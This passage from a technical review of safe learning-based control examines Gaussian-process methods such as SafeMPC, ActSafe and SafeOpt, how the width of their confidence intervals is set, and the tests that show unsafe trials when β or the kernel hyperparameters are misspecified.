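Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMPC keeps the system within its constraints for its entire operating time. Many earlier methods limited the probability of a violation only at each step. The guarantee requires a continuously differentiable kernel and a known bound on the norm of the model error, and its β has the same form as in the Lyapunov method.

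### Why early plans are short or timid

The one-variable machine shows how quickly the intervals can widen. Its slope a is 1.2, and we leave out the last two terms of the formula for simplicity. The table gives the half-width w for a plan that fixes its pushes in advance, and for one that also corrects 0.7 of any deviation from the planned state at each step.

| Steps ahead | Fixed pushes, βσ = 0.10 | With corrections, βσ = 0.10 | Fixed pushes, βσ = 0.03 |
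|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Suppose the known safe region runs from −0.5 to 0.5. With fixed pushes and βσ = 0.10, no four-step plan is acceptable, because the final interval is wider than the region. A three-step plan has to aim within 0.14 of the target. Once more data have reduced βσ to 0.03, even a five-step plan leaves plenty of room inside the region.

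Corrections keep the intervals narrow but use part of the motor's strength. At a half-width of 0.19, they may need 0.13 of the available 0.3. In a real GP, σ also rises with distance from the data, so the intervals widen faster for a plan that moves away from known states than for one that stays near them. PILCO would predict less spread than SafeMPC because it treats model error as independent noise at each step, which partly cancels out, while SafeMPC allows for the most harmful error at every step.

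Koller and colleagues tested the effect of plan length on a simulated pendulum. In each of 300 rounds, the program chose the most uncertain state and action from which a plan of T steps could still return to the safe region. With T = 1, it could go only one step outside the region and soon had little left to learn. With T = 4, it explored a much larger area and collected the most information. With T = 5, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that the program explored more cautiously. Berkenkamp expects the longest plans to work best once there is enough data, and suggests lengthening the plans as the model improves.

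### No crashes on the cart-pole

A short safety plan is a poor guide to long-term performance. A racing driver can plan an emergency stop by looking a short way ahead, but must look further to judge how a turn affects speed on the next straight. SafeMPC therefore makes two plans that share their first action. The safety plan uses the worst-case sets. The performance plan looks further ahead with an ordinary approximate prediction and uses the same kind of cost as PILCO, which favors uncertain states when the target is far away. This preference is acceptable because the safety plan excludes any first action that has no return path.

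Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole while moving from position −2 to 2.6 on a rail that ended at 3.0. The GP started with no data. They compared SafeMPC, using two-step safety plans, to a cautious controller that limited the predicted probability of a violation but had no return path. They ran each setting 48 times, in six repetitions of eight episodes.

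| Steps in performance plan | Failures, cautious control | Failures, SafeMPC | Final cost, cautious control | Final cost, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The costs are averages over successful runs only, so they leave out the cautious controller's crashes. With 15-step performance plans, SafeMPC avoided every crash, and its cost was only 7 percent higher. With shorter plans it stayed safe but performed badly, and without a performance plan it found no reasonable strategy.

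The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the worst-case sets, because SafeMPC also had a backup controller. Koller and colleagues attribute many of the cautious controller's failures with 15-step plans to cases where it found no acceptable plan and had nothing to fall back on. They designed SafeMPC's backup from a linear version of the true dynamics, whereas an engineer with a new machine would have to use an imperfect model. The GP combined a linear kernel with a Matérn kernel, and β was again fixed at 2.

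### Shields that leave an agent stuck

A shield, or safety filter, is a simpler way to combine learning with a return path. Any learning algorithm can propose actions, and the shield replaces those it cannot certify as safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies this idea with a GP and PILCO's formulas, which, unlike SafeMPC's sets, do not strictly bound the future states.

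Even a perfect shield can harm learning. Koller and colleagues give the example of an agent at position 0 on a number line that can move by −1, 0 or 1. Position −1 is unsafe and has a reward of 2, position 1 is safe and has a reward of 1, and all other positions have a reward of 0. A learner that ignores safety proposes moving to −1. A shield that substitutes the nearest safe action, staying at 0, keeps the agent there forever. A planner that considers reward and safety together moves to 1.

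Joint planning can get stuck in the same way as Safe-UCB. Berkenkamp describes three safe controllers, the best of which the agent has not yet certified. Trying the worst one once would provide the evidence needed to certify the best. But an agent that always runs the certified controller with the highest reward will keep choosing the mediocre one and never try the worst.

### Expanding first and earning reward later

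*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by splitting learning into two phases. In the first, the agent ignores reward and runs the safe controller whose trajectory passes through the most uncertain states. This shrinks σ where it is largest, which lets the agent certify more controllers as safe. After a set number of episodes, the agent switches to maximizing reward among the controllers it has certified. *ActSafe* defines safety by a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and requires the expected total cost of an episode to stay below a limit. This is weaker than SafeMPC's requirement, because a low average still allows occasional violations.

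To certify a controller, the agent calculates the controller's expected cost under the worst dynamics that fit the GP's confidence intervals. During exploration, it uses the same intervals optimistically and assumes whichever plausible dynamics would lead to the most informative states.

The theorem assumes that each component of the dynamics has an RKHS norm of at most B under a bounded kernel. It also assumes Lipschitz continuous dynamics and costs, Gaussian noise and at least one safe initial controller. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode then satisfies the cost limit, and the final controller is within ε of the best one reachable through H expansions of the safe set. The exploration phase has to last for n episodes, where n is the smallest number that satisfies

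n / (γβ⁴) ≥ K (H + 1) T⁶ / ε²

T is the number of steps per episode, and K collects constants such as the noise level and the largest possible reward. Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side, and doubling T multiplies it by 64. Such an n is certain to exist only if γβ⁴ grows more slowly than n. With the usual β, which grows like the square root of γ, this condition holds for the squared exponential kernel but can fail for kernels that allow very rough functions.

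According to As and colleagues, this is the first guarantee of both safety and a finite number of episodes for model-based learning with continuous states and actions. They note that the Lyapunov method needs a simulator that can start from any state, and that SafeMPC has no guarantee of reaching the best controller.

In tests with GPs on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole, ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the posterior mean alone did incur costs, as did an exploration method without safety constraints. Because the posterior-mean version differs from ActSafe only in ignoring σ when it judges safety, this comparison isolates the effect of uncertainty better than the SafeMPC comparison does. ActSafe's caution led to a somewhat lower score when the agents later had to swing up the pendulum. Even in these tests, ActSafe approximated the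 worst-case cost, which is too hard to compute exactly.

### A single run without resets

ActSafe returns the system to its starting state after every episode, but a car or a drone may have no such reset. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) provides a guarantee for one continuous run. As in SafeMPC, every plan must be safe and lead back to a known safe region under all plausible dynamics. The plan must also reach a state of high uncertainty under at least one of these dynamics.

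The agent learns something whether or not the real system follows that optimistic prediction. If the system stays close to the predicted path, it reaches the uncertain state and the agent takes a measurement there. If it departs by more than small errors could explain, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the measurements from that stretch are informative.

Small errors compound as before, and this determines how large a departure from the prediction they could explain. Suppose the model error and noise together are at most 0.1 per step, and the dynamics can amplify a deviation by a factor of 1.2 at each step. The real path can then be up to 0.74 from the prediction after five steps, as in the table for SafeMPC. The agent therefore has to aim for states uncertain enough to remain informative even if it misses them by that much.

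With high probability, the agent stays safe throughout and learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time. The noise limits that accuracy. The agent can discover only the safe controllers that it can reach from its initial ones through a continuous series of safe controllers. SafeOpt's reachable safe set has the same restriction. Prajapat and colleagues applied the method to car racing and to drone flight under aerodynamic disturbances, and report that it quickly approached the best performance without becoming unsafe.

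Their proof assumes that the kernel is at most 1 for any input paired with itself and that the agent knows a limit B on the norm of each component of the dynamics. The scaling factor is

β = B + √( ln det(I + K/σₙ²) + 2 ln(m/δ) )

where m is the number of state variables and K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs. Apart from B, the agent can calculate everything in this formula. With B = 1, two state variables, a noise variance of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, β is 4.5 after one measurement and 8.3 after ten measurements at widely separated inputs. These values show how far the fixed β = 2 in the pendulum and cart-pole experiments is from what such a proof requires.

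### Models that are fast enough

An exact GP's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a particular problem for planners because they query the model many times per step. SafeMPC kept at most 150 measurements, chosen for how informative they were. The cart-pole runs produced up to 400, and using them all would have made the matrix calculation take about 19 times as long. With fixed hyperparameters, discarding data can only increase σ, so the intervals become wider and the agent more cautious.

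Random Fourier features are another way to speed up the GP. The squared exponential kernel equals the average of cos(ω(x − x')) over frequencies ω drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Averaging over a fixed number of random frequencies instead turns the GP into a linear model with a fixed number of weights, so its matrices don't grow with the data. But this approximation can make an agent overconfident. Once the measurements have determined all the weights, the predictive standard deviation σ is small everywhere, even far from the data, where an exact GP would return to its prior uncertainty.

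*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses a model of this type to learn the dynamics of a simulated cart-pole. Its planner tries 500 random action sequences of 50 steps each, far longer than SafeMPC's safety plans. The system stayed safe during learning when the safety constraint included the model's uncertainty, but not in the two versions that ignored that uncertainty.

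For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural networks, each of which learns the dynamics from the same data. The planner requires a low cost under every network, so a few sampled models replace the full worst-case set. Each model's errors are consistent from step to step, so the planner does not have to allow for combinations of errors that no single model would make.

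A few samples can easily miss the worst case, however. If the true dynamics and N sampled models all come from the same distribution, and the agent chooses its plan without looking at the samples, the plan will do worse under the true dynamics than under every sampled model with probability 1/(N + 1). That is 17 percent for five samples and 1 percent for 99. A planner that optimizes against the samples tends to do worse, because it favors plans whose danger the samples miss.

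On three robot tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, ActSafe violated the cost limit far less than three competing methods, although one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. In harder versions with rare rewards, ActSafe exceeded the limit only once. Because networks with random initial weights give no useful warning about unfamiliar states, all the methods began with 200,000 steps of data collection, less than 5 percent of the total, in which safety did not count. The GP versions needed only a safe initial controller and a prior.

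## Ten thousand runs of SafeOpt with the wrong interval width

In most of the quadrotor, pendulum and cart-pole experiments so far, the designers fixed β at 2, although their proofs required a larger value that grows with the data. A few safe runs on a real machine cannot show whether 2 is enough, because nobody knows the machine's true function. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of a set of simulated functions they knew exactly, and varied the width of the confidence intervals.

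### What a valid β has to achieve

The scaling factors βₜ, one for each step t, are valid if they give uniform coverage of a fixed function f with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold even when the agent chooses each input based on its earlier readings, so that noise in those readings affects where it measures next.

Most analyses of SafeOpt and its variants use a formula that Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved for this setting:

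βₜ = B + R √( 2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

B, the upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, accounts for the error that the posterior mean could make even with noise-free readings. R limits the size of the noise, and for Gaussian noise it is the standard deviation. The interval width depends on the permitted failure probability δ only through a logarithm, so a stricter guarantee widens the interval only a little. Lowering δ from 1 percent to 0.01 percent raises ln(1/δ) from 4.6 to 9.2.

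The remaining term, γₜ₋₁, is the maximum information gain, the most that t − 1 measurements could reveal about f if the agent placed them as informatively as possible. For a particular set of measurements, the information gain is

½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²)

as *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), the paper that introduced GP-UCB, explains. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the first measurement gains 2.3 units. A second one at the same input adds only 0.3, while one far away adds another 2.3.

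β rises as the agent learns more because each measurement in a new place brings new noise, which adds another possible source of error to the posterior mean. The interval usually still narrows, because σ falls faster than β rises.

The GP-UCB paper had an earlier formula with much larger constants, √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)). With γ = 10, t = 10 and δ = 0.01, it gives a β of about 990 for any moderate B. No agent could certify anything useful with intervals that wide, which may be why engineers turned to constants such as 2.

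### A version that a computer can evaluate

Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula is far tighter, but γ is a maximum over all possible sets of inputs and can be hard to calculate. A bound in Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis avoids this by using the measurements that the agent has actually taken:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √( 2 ln( det(I + Kₜ/λ)^½ / δ ) )

Here λ is the noise variance assumed in the GP. If it equals the true variance of Gaussian noise, R/√λ is 1 and the formula becomes

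βₜ = B + √( ln det(I + Kₜ/σₙ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

The determinant term is twice the information gained so far. Prajapat and colleagues used the same formula, adjusted for several state variables, in their method for exploring without resets.

In a preprint of their paper, Fiedler and colleagues left out the square root on the determinant (the exponent ½ above). The next line of their derivation is correct only with the root, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), which derives the bound from the same thesis, includes it. Leaving out the root would count the information twice, which would make an agent more cautious than necessary.

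The thesis bound has rarely been used. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) presents a nearly equivalent inequality with a simpler proof. In control engineering, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe had already argued for a similar determinant formula in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021). They pointed out that a controller needs its intervals only after the data arrive, so it need not plan for the most informative data possible.

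The table gives β − B for δ = 0.01 and the same signal and noise variances as before.

| Measurements | All at one input | All at inputs far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 21.7 |

Every value is well above 2, even before adding B. The right-hand column is an extreme case because a hundred inputs on a short interval cannot all be far apart.

When all the inputs are fixed in advance, known bounds grow only with the logarithm of the number of measurements. For agents that adapt, *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that any formula valid for every kernel must grow at least in proportion to √γ, so a better proof cannot remove the information term in general. The proof uses a kernel and a rule for choosing inputs under which the error at one fixed input reaches that size with probability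 at least 6/11. It is still unknown whether the term is necessary for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, which nearly all the agents described so far use. For the squared exponential kernel with one input variable, γ grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of t, so any necessary growth in β would be slow.

### How often an interval of two standard deviations fails

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the intervals without an agent. They generated 100 random functions on [0, 1], using a squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 0.14. Each function was a weighted sum of randomly selected basis functions, rescaled to a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 readings at random inputs, with a noise variance of 0.01.

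The GP had the correct kernel, lengthscale and noise variance. For each of the 10,000 data sets, a program checked on a fine grid whether the interval μ(x) ± 2σ(x) contained the whole function. The interval missed the function somewhere in 2,727 of them.

The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is larger than the average. If the interval had either always failed or never failed for each function, with the same average, the standard deviation would have been about 4,450. The actual figure is not far below that, so the interval must have held almost every time for many functions and failed almost every time for some others.

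The average of 27 percent therefore describes few of the functions. An engineer has one machine with one response function, and collecting new data changes the noise but not the function. If the function is one of the bad ones, the new interval will probably miss it too.

The theory explains such failures, because a function of norm 10 can differ from the posterior mean by as much as 10 standard deviations even with noise-free data. The actual difference depends on the function's shape and on where the measurements lie.

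The published version of the paper gives the test interval as 0 to 1, but the preprint gives it as −2 to 2, with measurements only between 0 and 1. Both report the same counts. If the preprint is right, many of the misses may have occurred far from any data. They would still violate uniform coverage, but they would be weaker evidence about the confidence intervals near the measurements.

### From a missed interval to an unsafe trial

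An interval can fail to contain the function without causing an accident, because the function may lie above the interval, or below it at a setting the agent never tries. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself on functions generated in the same way.

They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, by 0.2 of its standard deviation, so that every function had both safe and unsafe regions. SafeOpt received a Lipschitz constant 10 percent above the steepest slope they found on a fine grid. For one function, they report these results from 10,000 runs per setting:

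| How β was set | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm, B = 10 | 0 |
| Formula with too low a norm, B = 2.5 | 1,338 |

The formula used δ = 0.01, so a valid β would allow about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. Underestimating the norm led to 13 times as many, even though the formula was otherwise correct.

This comparison isolates the scale of the interval, because the kernel, lengthscale and noise variance all matched the true function and the Lipschitz constant was slightly conservative. The GP correctly modeled how smooth the function was and where its own predictions were least certain, but multiplying σ by too small a number was enough to make the agent unsafe.

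However, 2,862 in 10,000 is not a general failure rate for SafeOpt with β = 2. Fiedler and colleagues chose this function because it produced many violations. That is a fair way to test a guarantee that should hold for every function of norm 10, since a single counterexample refutes it, but it does not show how common such functions are. Their results for all 100 functions, again with 10,000 runs each, give a better idea:

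| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe trial, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never started exploring | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final score | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

The final score is on a scale where 0 percent is the safety threshold and 100 percent is the best value of the function anywhere.

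The function in the first table was the worst of the 100, with a failure rate seven times the average. The average, about 4 percent, depends on how the researchers generated the functions. They note that sums of these basis functions look bumpier than sums of kernel-shaped bumps and seem to be harder for the intervals to cover. Real machines may have easier or harder response functions, and this kind of simulation can't show which.

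With the correct norm, a million runs produced no unsafe trials, although the guarantee would have allowed about 10,000 failures. The formula has to work for the least favorable function and choice of inputs, so it gives a wider interval than most functions require. Some runs were also safe because the agent never explored.

### Why a generous norm bound stops the search

Choosing a very large B to avoid the danger of too small a one keeps many runs from starting, as the last two columns of the table show. With B set to the correct norm, 30 percent of the runs never started, and doubling B raised this to 68 percent.

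The earlier example with a reading of 1.5 at x = 0 shows why. With β = 2, the agent certified everything within a distance of 0.66. Using the determinant formula with δ = 0.01 instead gives the following distances after the same reading:

| Assumed norm bound B | β | Certified distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 23.7 | none |

With B = 20, the lower bound at x = 0 is −0.87, so the agent cannot certify even the action it has just measured as safe. Repeating the measurement helps because it reduces σ at that input. After ten readings that average 1.5, the lower bound is about 0.7. But each repetition uses a trial, and Fiedler and colleagues allowed only 20 per run in their main experiments because trials on real hardware are expensive.

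### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

SafeOpt with a valid β therefore needs a B that is above the true norm but not far above it. An engineer may know that a motor's torque is limited, or that a small change in a setting has a limited effect on the outcome. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found none that converts such knowledge into a value for B.

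One way to describe the norm is to split the function into waves of different frequencies and give the fast ones more weight. With the squared exponential kernel, a ripple that repeats every two lengthscales adds roughly 12 times as much to the norm as a slow variation of the same height, and one that repeats every lengthscale adds roughly 19,000 times as much. A ripple too small to matter for safety, or even to see in the data, could therefore dominate the norm, and knowing the function's range and steepest slope would not rule this out.

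Other ways of calculating the norm use the function's values at a finite set of inputs, but in general they give only lower bounds. They also require exact values, but the agent has only noisy readings and must choose B before it can safely collect many of them.

If the lengthscale is wrong, there may be no norm bound B that is large enough. For some pairs of squared exponential kernels, a function with a finite norm under one has no finite norm under the other.

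In 2021, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe hoped that engineers could derive norm bounds from knowledge of their field, and left the method to future work. But in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on such a bound. They propose basing safety on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise instead.

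### The case for a constant

Engineers who use a constant β, usually between 2 and 4, have reported success on real machines, such as Berkenkamp and colleagues' quadrotor. For this reason, Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant β can be a useful heuristic. In the simulations, β = 2 also gave better final scores than the valid formula and left far fewer runs stuck at the start.

A constant β can also give wider intervals than its value suggests, because β is only one of the settings that determine their width. If the noise is negligible, multiplying the prior standard deviation by 5 makes σ(x) five times as large everywhere. It also divides the function's norm by 5, so a function of norm 10 becomes one of norm 2, which β = 2 is certain to cover. An engineer who chooses a large signal variance and a short lengthscale, as Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend, may therefore get intervals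 that are wide enough. But to choose that prior, the engineer has to know how large and how rough the function could be, just as they would to choose B.

The record on hardware is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose ten teams each tune a different machine once, and each machine's function is like a random one from the simulations. With β = 2, there is a 67 percent chance that no team has an unsafe trial. We would therefore expect a handful of successful projects even if the method fails in 4 percent of runs on average and in 29 percent on the worst machine.

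Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a failure does. If a laboratory robot can survive a fall, a few failures are tolerable, and a constant β is a reasonable way to keep them rare. Fiedler and colleagues call this cautious Bayesian optimization, to distinguish it from the problem SafeOpt was meant to solve, where every unsafe trial is very damaging.

They object that nobody can find the right constant for that stricter problem by experiment, because an engineer who starts with β = 2 and raises it after a crash has already had the accident the algorithm was supposed to prevent. There is also no principled way to derive a constant from the properties of the machine, whereas B, R and δ in the valid formulas each have a definite meaning, even if nobody can supply B.

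## Kernel settings estimated from too little data

In the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, the GP had the correct kernel, lengthscale and noise variance, and only the scaling factor β was wrong. An engineer with a new machine must also guess the other settings or estimate them from data. In the example with a single reading of 1.5 at x = 0, the agent certifies every point within 0.66 lengthscales of the reading. Changing the assumed lengthscale from 1 to 2 extends the certified distance from 0.66 to 1.32 without any new data.

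The prior variance at a single input does not depend on the lengthscale, so a reading of 1.5 is equally probable under both lengthscales and does not help determine which is right.

### Fitting the settings to the data

Most programs choose the hyperparameters that maximize the marginal likelihood of the observed data. For n measurements, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀA⁻¹y − ½ log det A − (n/2) log 2π

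with A = K + σₙ²I. The first term lowers the score of settings under which the readings are surprising. The second lowers the score of very flexible settings, which spread their probability over many possible data sets.

If the likelihood has a sharp peak, the true settings probably lie near it. But Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) point out in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* that the peak is often flat when there are few data, because short and long lengthscales explain the data about equally well. The true lengthscale may then be much shorter than the fitted one.

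The two readings from the earlier example, 1.5 at x = 0 and 1.4 at x = 0.6, show how large this effect can be. In the table, the signal variance stays at 1 and the noise variance at 0.01, and only the lengthscale changes.

| Lengthscale | Likelihood, relative to lengthscale 1 | Right edge of the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.52 |
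| 10 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| infinite | 3.5 | none |

The likelihood keeps rising with the lengthscale, so the best fit is an infinite lengthscale, which makes the function constant. The lower confidence bound is then 1.30 everywhere, and the agent certifies every action as safe. Yet the data are only 3.5 times as likely under this model as under the one with lengthscale 1, which is weak evidence for certifying every action.

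Lengthscales fitted to only two readings are often far too long. If the readings are 0.6 apart and come from functions with lengthscale 1, the fitted lengthscale is at least double the true value in about 42 percent of cases, and infinite in about 19 percent. A safe agent is especially prone to this error because its first measurements must be close to the starting point, and most smooth functions look nearly flat over such a short distance. The fit is therefore least reliable at the start, when the agent most needs to be cautious.

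Stenger and colleagues recommend using a hyperprior, a probability distribution over the hyperparameters, to keep the fit within realistic ranges. They also suggest repeating the first trial several times to find a realistic range for the noise. In their review, they report good results from pushing the fit toward longer lengthscales when there are many parameters to tune. The advice about lengthscales is for ordinary optimization, where a lengthscale that is too long wastes some trials, but in a safe agent it can lead to an unsafe action.

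Another method, by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, gradually shortens the lengthscale during the search, so that the optimizer eventually finds the best setting even if the first lengthscale was too long. Capone and colleagues consider this unhelpful for safety, where the agent relies on σ(x) to judge the risk of its decisions.

### A race car with an optimistic prior

The clearest case of a wrong prior on a real machine comes from the race car that Wischnewski and colleagues tuned in 2019. Stenger and colleagues cite this work for safety violations caused by misspecified hyperparameters, but the paper's own abstract reports safe operation. The full paper, reprinted in Wischnewski's *Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing* (2023), shows that the two statements concern different tests.

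The car was the DevBot 2.0, a full-size electric racer. Its planning software uses acceleration limits to calculate the speed for each part of the track, and SafeOpt tuned a factor θ that scales those limits. A higher θ gives a faster lap. After each lap, the program measured how far the car had strayed from its line, how much the wheels had slipped, and the difference in sideways slip between the front and rear tires. Each quantity had its own GP and upper limit, which was 10 percent for wheel slip.

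These GPs did not have a prior mean of zero. From manual driving, the engineers believed that factors below 1.0 were not critical for safety, so they gave each quantity the prior mean

limit × exp(5.5(θ − 1))

This reaches the limit exactly at θ = 1. For wheel slip, the prior standard deviation was 1 percentage point. At θ = 0.83 the prior mean is 3.9 percent, and two standard deviations above it is 5.9 percent, well below 10 percent. With β = 2, the wheel-slip GP accepted every factor up to 0.96 based on the engineers' belief alone, before the car had driven a lap.

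The abstract's claim of reliable and safe operation refers to simulations, with ten runs of 50 laps for each of two brake setups. The median final factor was 0.94 with normal brakes and 0.90 with brakes miscalibrated by 30 percent. On the real car, at the Monteblanco circuit in Spain, some of the 14 laps broke the wheel-slip limit. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the prior mean function and the car's behavior, not to the lengthscale.

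The car did not crash, the safety driver reported no instability, and the measurements showed none. Wischnewski and colleagues concluded that the 10 percent limit had been too strict. The search ended at a factor of 0.83, below the 0.9 that the engineers had found by hand.

A short lengthscale, which engineers usually treat as the cautious choice, is cautious only if the prior mean makes unfamiliar settings look unsafe. With an optimistic prior mean, evidence of danger at one setting has little effect on the predictions for nearby ones. For example, the lap at θ = 0.5 began from standstill and produced high wheel slip. Because the lengthscale was 0.04, the correlation with a factor 0.1 higher was only 0.07, and the reading barely changed the predictions there. Under the prior mean, those factors still looked safe, so the search continued.

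### Allowing for every plausible lengthscale

Capone and colleagues build an interval that allows for a range of lengthscales instead of relying on one fitted value. They update a hyperprior with the marginal likelihood, which gives a probability for each lengthscale given the data. They then find the narrowest range, from ℓ₁ to ℓ₂, that contains the true lengthscale with probability at least 1 − δ.

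A shorter lengthscale generally means more uncertainty between measurements. Capone and colleagues prove that for every lengthscale ℓ in the range,

σ(x; ℓ) ≤ γ σ(x; ℓ₁), with γ = √(ℓ₂/ℓ₁)

The standard deviation for the shortest plausible lengthscale, multiplied by γ, therefore covers all the others. With several input variables, γ² is the product of the ratios for all of them. The posterior mean also depends on the lengthscale, and a second term accounts for this. The robust interval is μ(x) ± β'σ(x; ℓ₁), where

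β' = γ (β + 2‖y‖/σₙ)

Here β is the largest of the factors valid for the individual lengthscales in the range, and ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared readings. If each of those factors gives uniform coverage with probability 1 − ρ, the robust interval has uniform coverage with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ). The method can also allow for unknown signal and noise variances.

This Bayesian guarantee assumes that the lengthscale is drawn from the hyperprior and the function is then drawn from the GP with that lengthscale. With few data, the choice of hyperprior matters a great deal. In the example with two readings, a uniform hyperprior from 0.1 to 3 gives a narrowest 95 percent range of 0.63 to 3, which includes the true lengthscale of 1. Extending the hyperprior to 10 changes the range to 1.6 to 10, which excludes the true value, because the likelihood is slightly higher for long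 lengthscales and the hyperprior now includes many more of them.

The full formula is also too cautious to use here. With the range from 0.63 to 3 and β = 2, β' is 94. The lower bound is about −8 even at x = 0, where the agent has just measured 1.5.

### Testing the robust interval

Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical factor is very large. They dropped it in their experiments, so the guarantee does not cover the interval they tested. They instead used a factor of √2 for both the robust interval and the ordinary GP interval, so the only difference was that the robust one used the standard deviation for the shortest plausible lengthscales. They argue that the posterior means often differed little, and that the standard deviation always rose as the lengthscale fell in their tests with the squared exponential kernel.

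The same shortcut works fairly well in the two-reading example if the hyperprior is reasonable. With β = 2, if the posterior mean is computed with lengthscale 3 and the standard deviation with lengthscale 0.63, the safe set ends at 1.14, slightly short of the 1.24 it reaches with the correct lengthscale. With the hyperprior that extends to 10, the mean is computed with lengthscale 10 and the standard deviation with lengthscale 1.6, and the safe set ends at 2.26.

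The main experiments used public data sets and counted how many test readings fell outside the interval. A third method averaged the GP's predictions over all plausible settings instead of using the worst case.

| Data set | Measurements | Ordinary GP | Averaged GP | Robust interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
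| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa | 50 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa | 300 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine quality | 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 97% | too slow | 1% |

A correct Gaussian interval of this width would miss about 16 percent of the values. The ordinary GP's intervals were therefore too wide on the wine data and far too narrow on the house prices and the robot arm. Averaging over the settings helped less than using the most cautious one, because long lengthscales still contribute to an average.

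The robust interval was at least as wide as the ordinary one in these tests, so it could not have had more violations, and the paper doesn't report how much wider it was. The test also compares the intervals with noisy readings, although the standard deviation in the paper's formula covers only uncertainty about the function. Some of the violations may therefore come from noise rather than errors in the lengthscale.

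The practical benefit is clearer in a control experiment, which steered a simulated one-joint robot arm to a target using GPs fitted to only 10 measurements. The controller corrected errors more strongly where the interval was wider, so caution here meant a firmer correction rather than avoiding a region. In 100 simulations from random starting states, the robust interval kept the tracking error within the desired limit, while the ordinary and averaged GPs did not. Their standard deviations rose too slowly away from the data, so the corrections there were too weak.

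### Known limits on values and slopes

Engineers often know roughly how large a quantity can become or how fast it can change. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, use this knowledge to restrict the hyperparameters. They still maximize the marginal likelihood, but only over settings that give a reasonable probability to functions with the known extreme values and slopes.

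For a squared exponential kernel with signal standard deviation s and lengthscale ℓ, the slope at any point has standard deviation s/ℓ. A long lengthscale therefore makes steep functions unlikely. Lederer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the steepest upward slope of a function drawn from the prior is at most c·s/ℓ, where c depends on δ and, through a logarithm, on the lengthscale and the size of the search region. If an engineer knows the real slope can exceed this bound, the prior is too smooth and the program rejects it.

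In the two-reading example, this would exclude the infinite lengthscale but little else. If the function can have a slope of 2 and the agent searches an interval of length 4, then with s = 1 and δ = 0.5, c is about 26, so the constraint rejects only lengthscales above 13. Lederer and colleagues describe their constraints as necessary conditions, and settings that satisfy them can still be far too smooth.

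One of their tests is a good model of an agent that has seen only part of its world. The function has two inputs. It is nearly zero in one half of the region and rises almost linearly from −8 to 8 in the other. All 20 measurements came from the flat half. An ordinary fit to them would suggest that the function is flat everywhere, and more measurements from the same half would only reinforce that result. The constraints added the information that values up to 8 and slopes up to 400 were possible.

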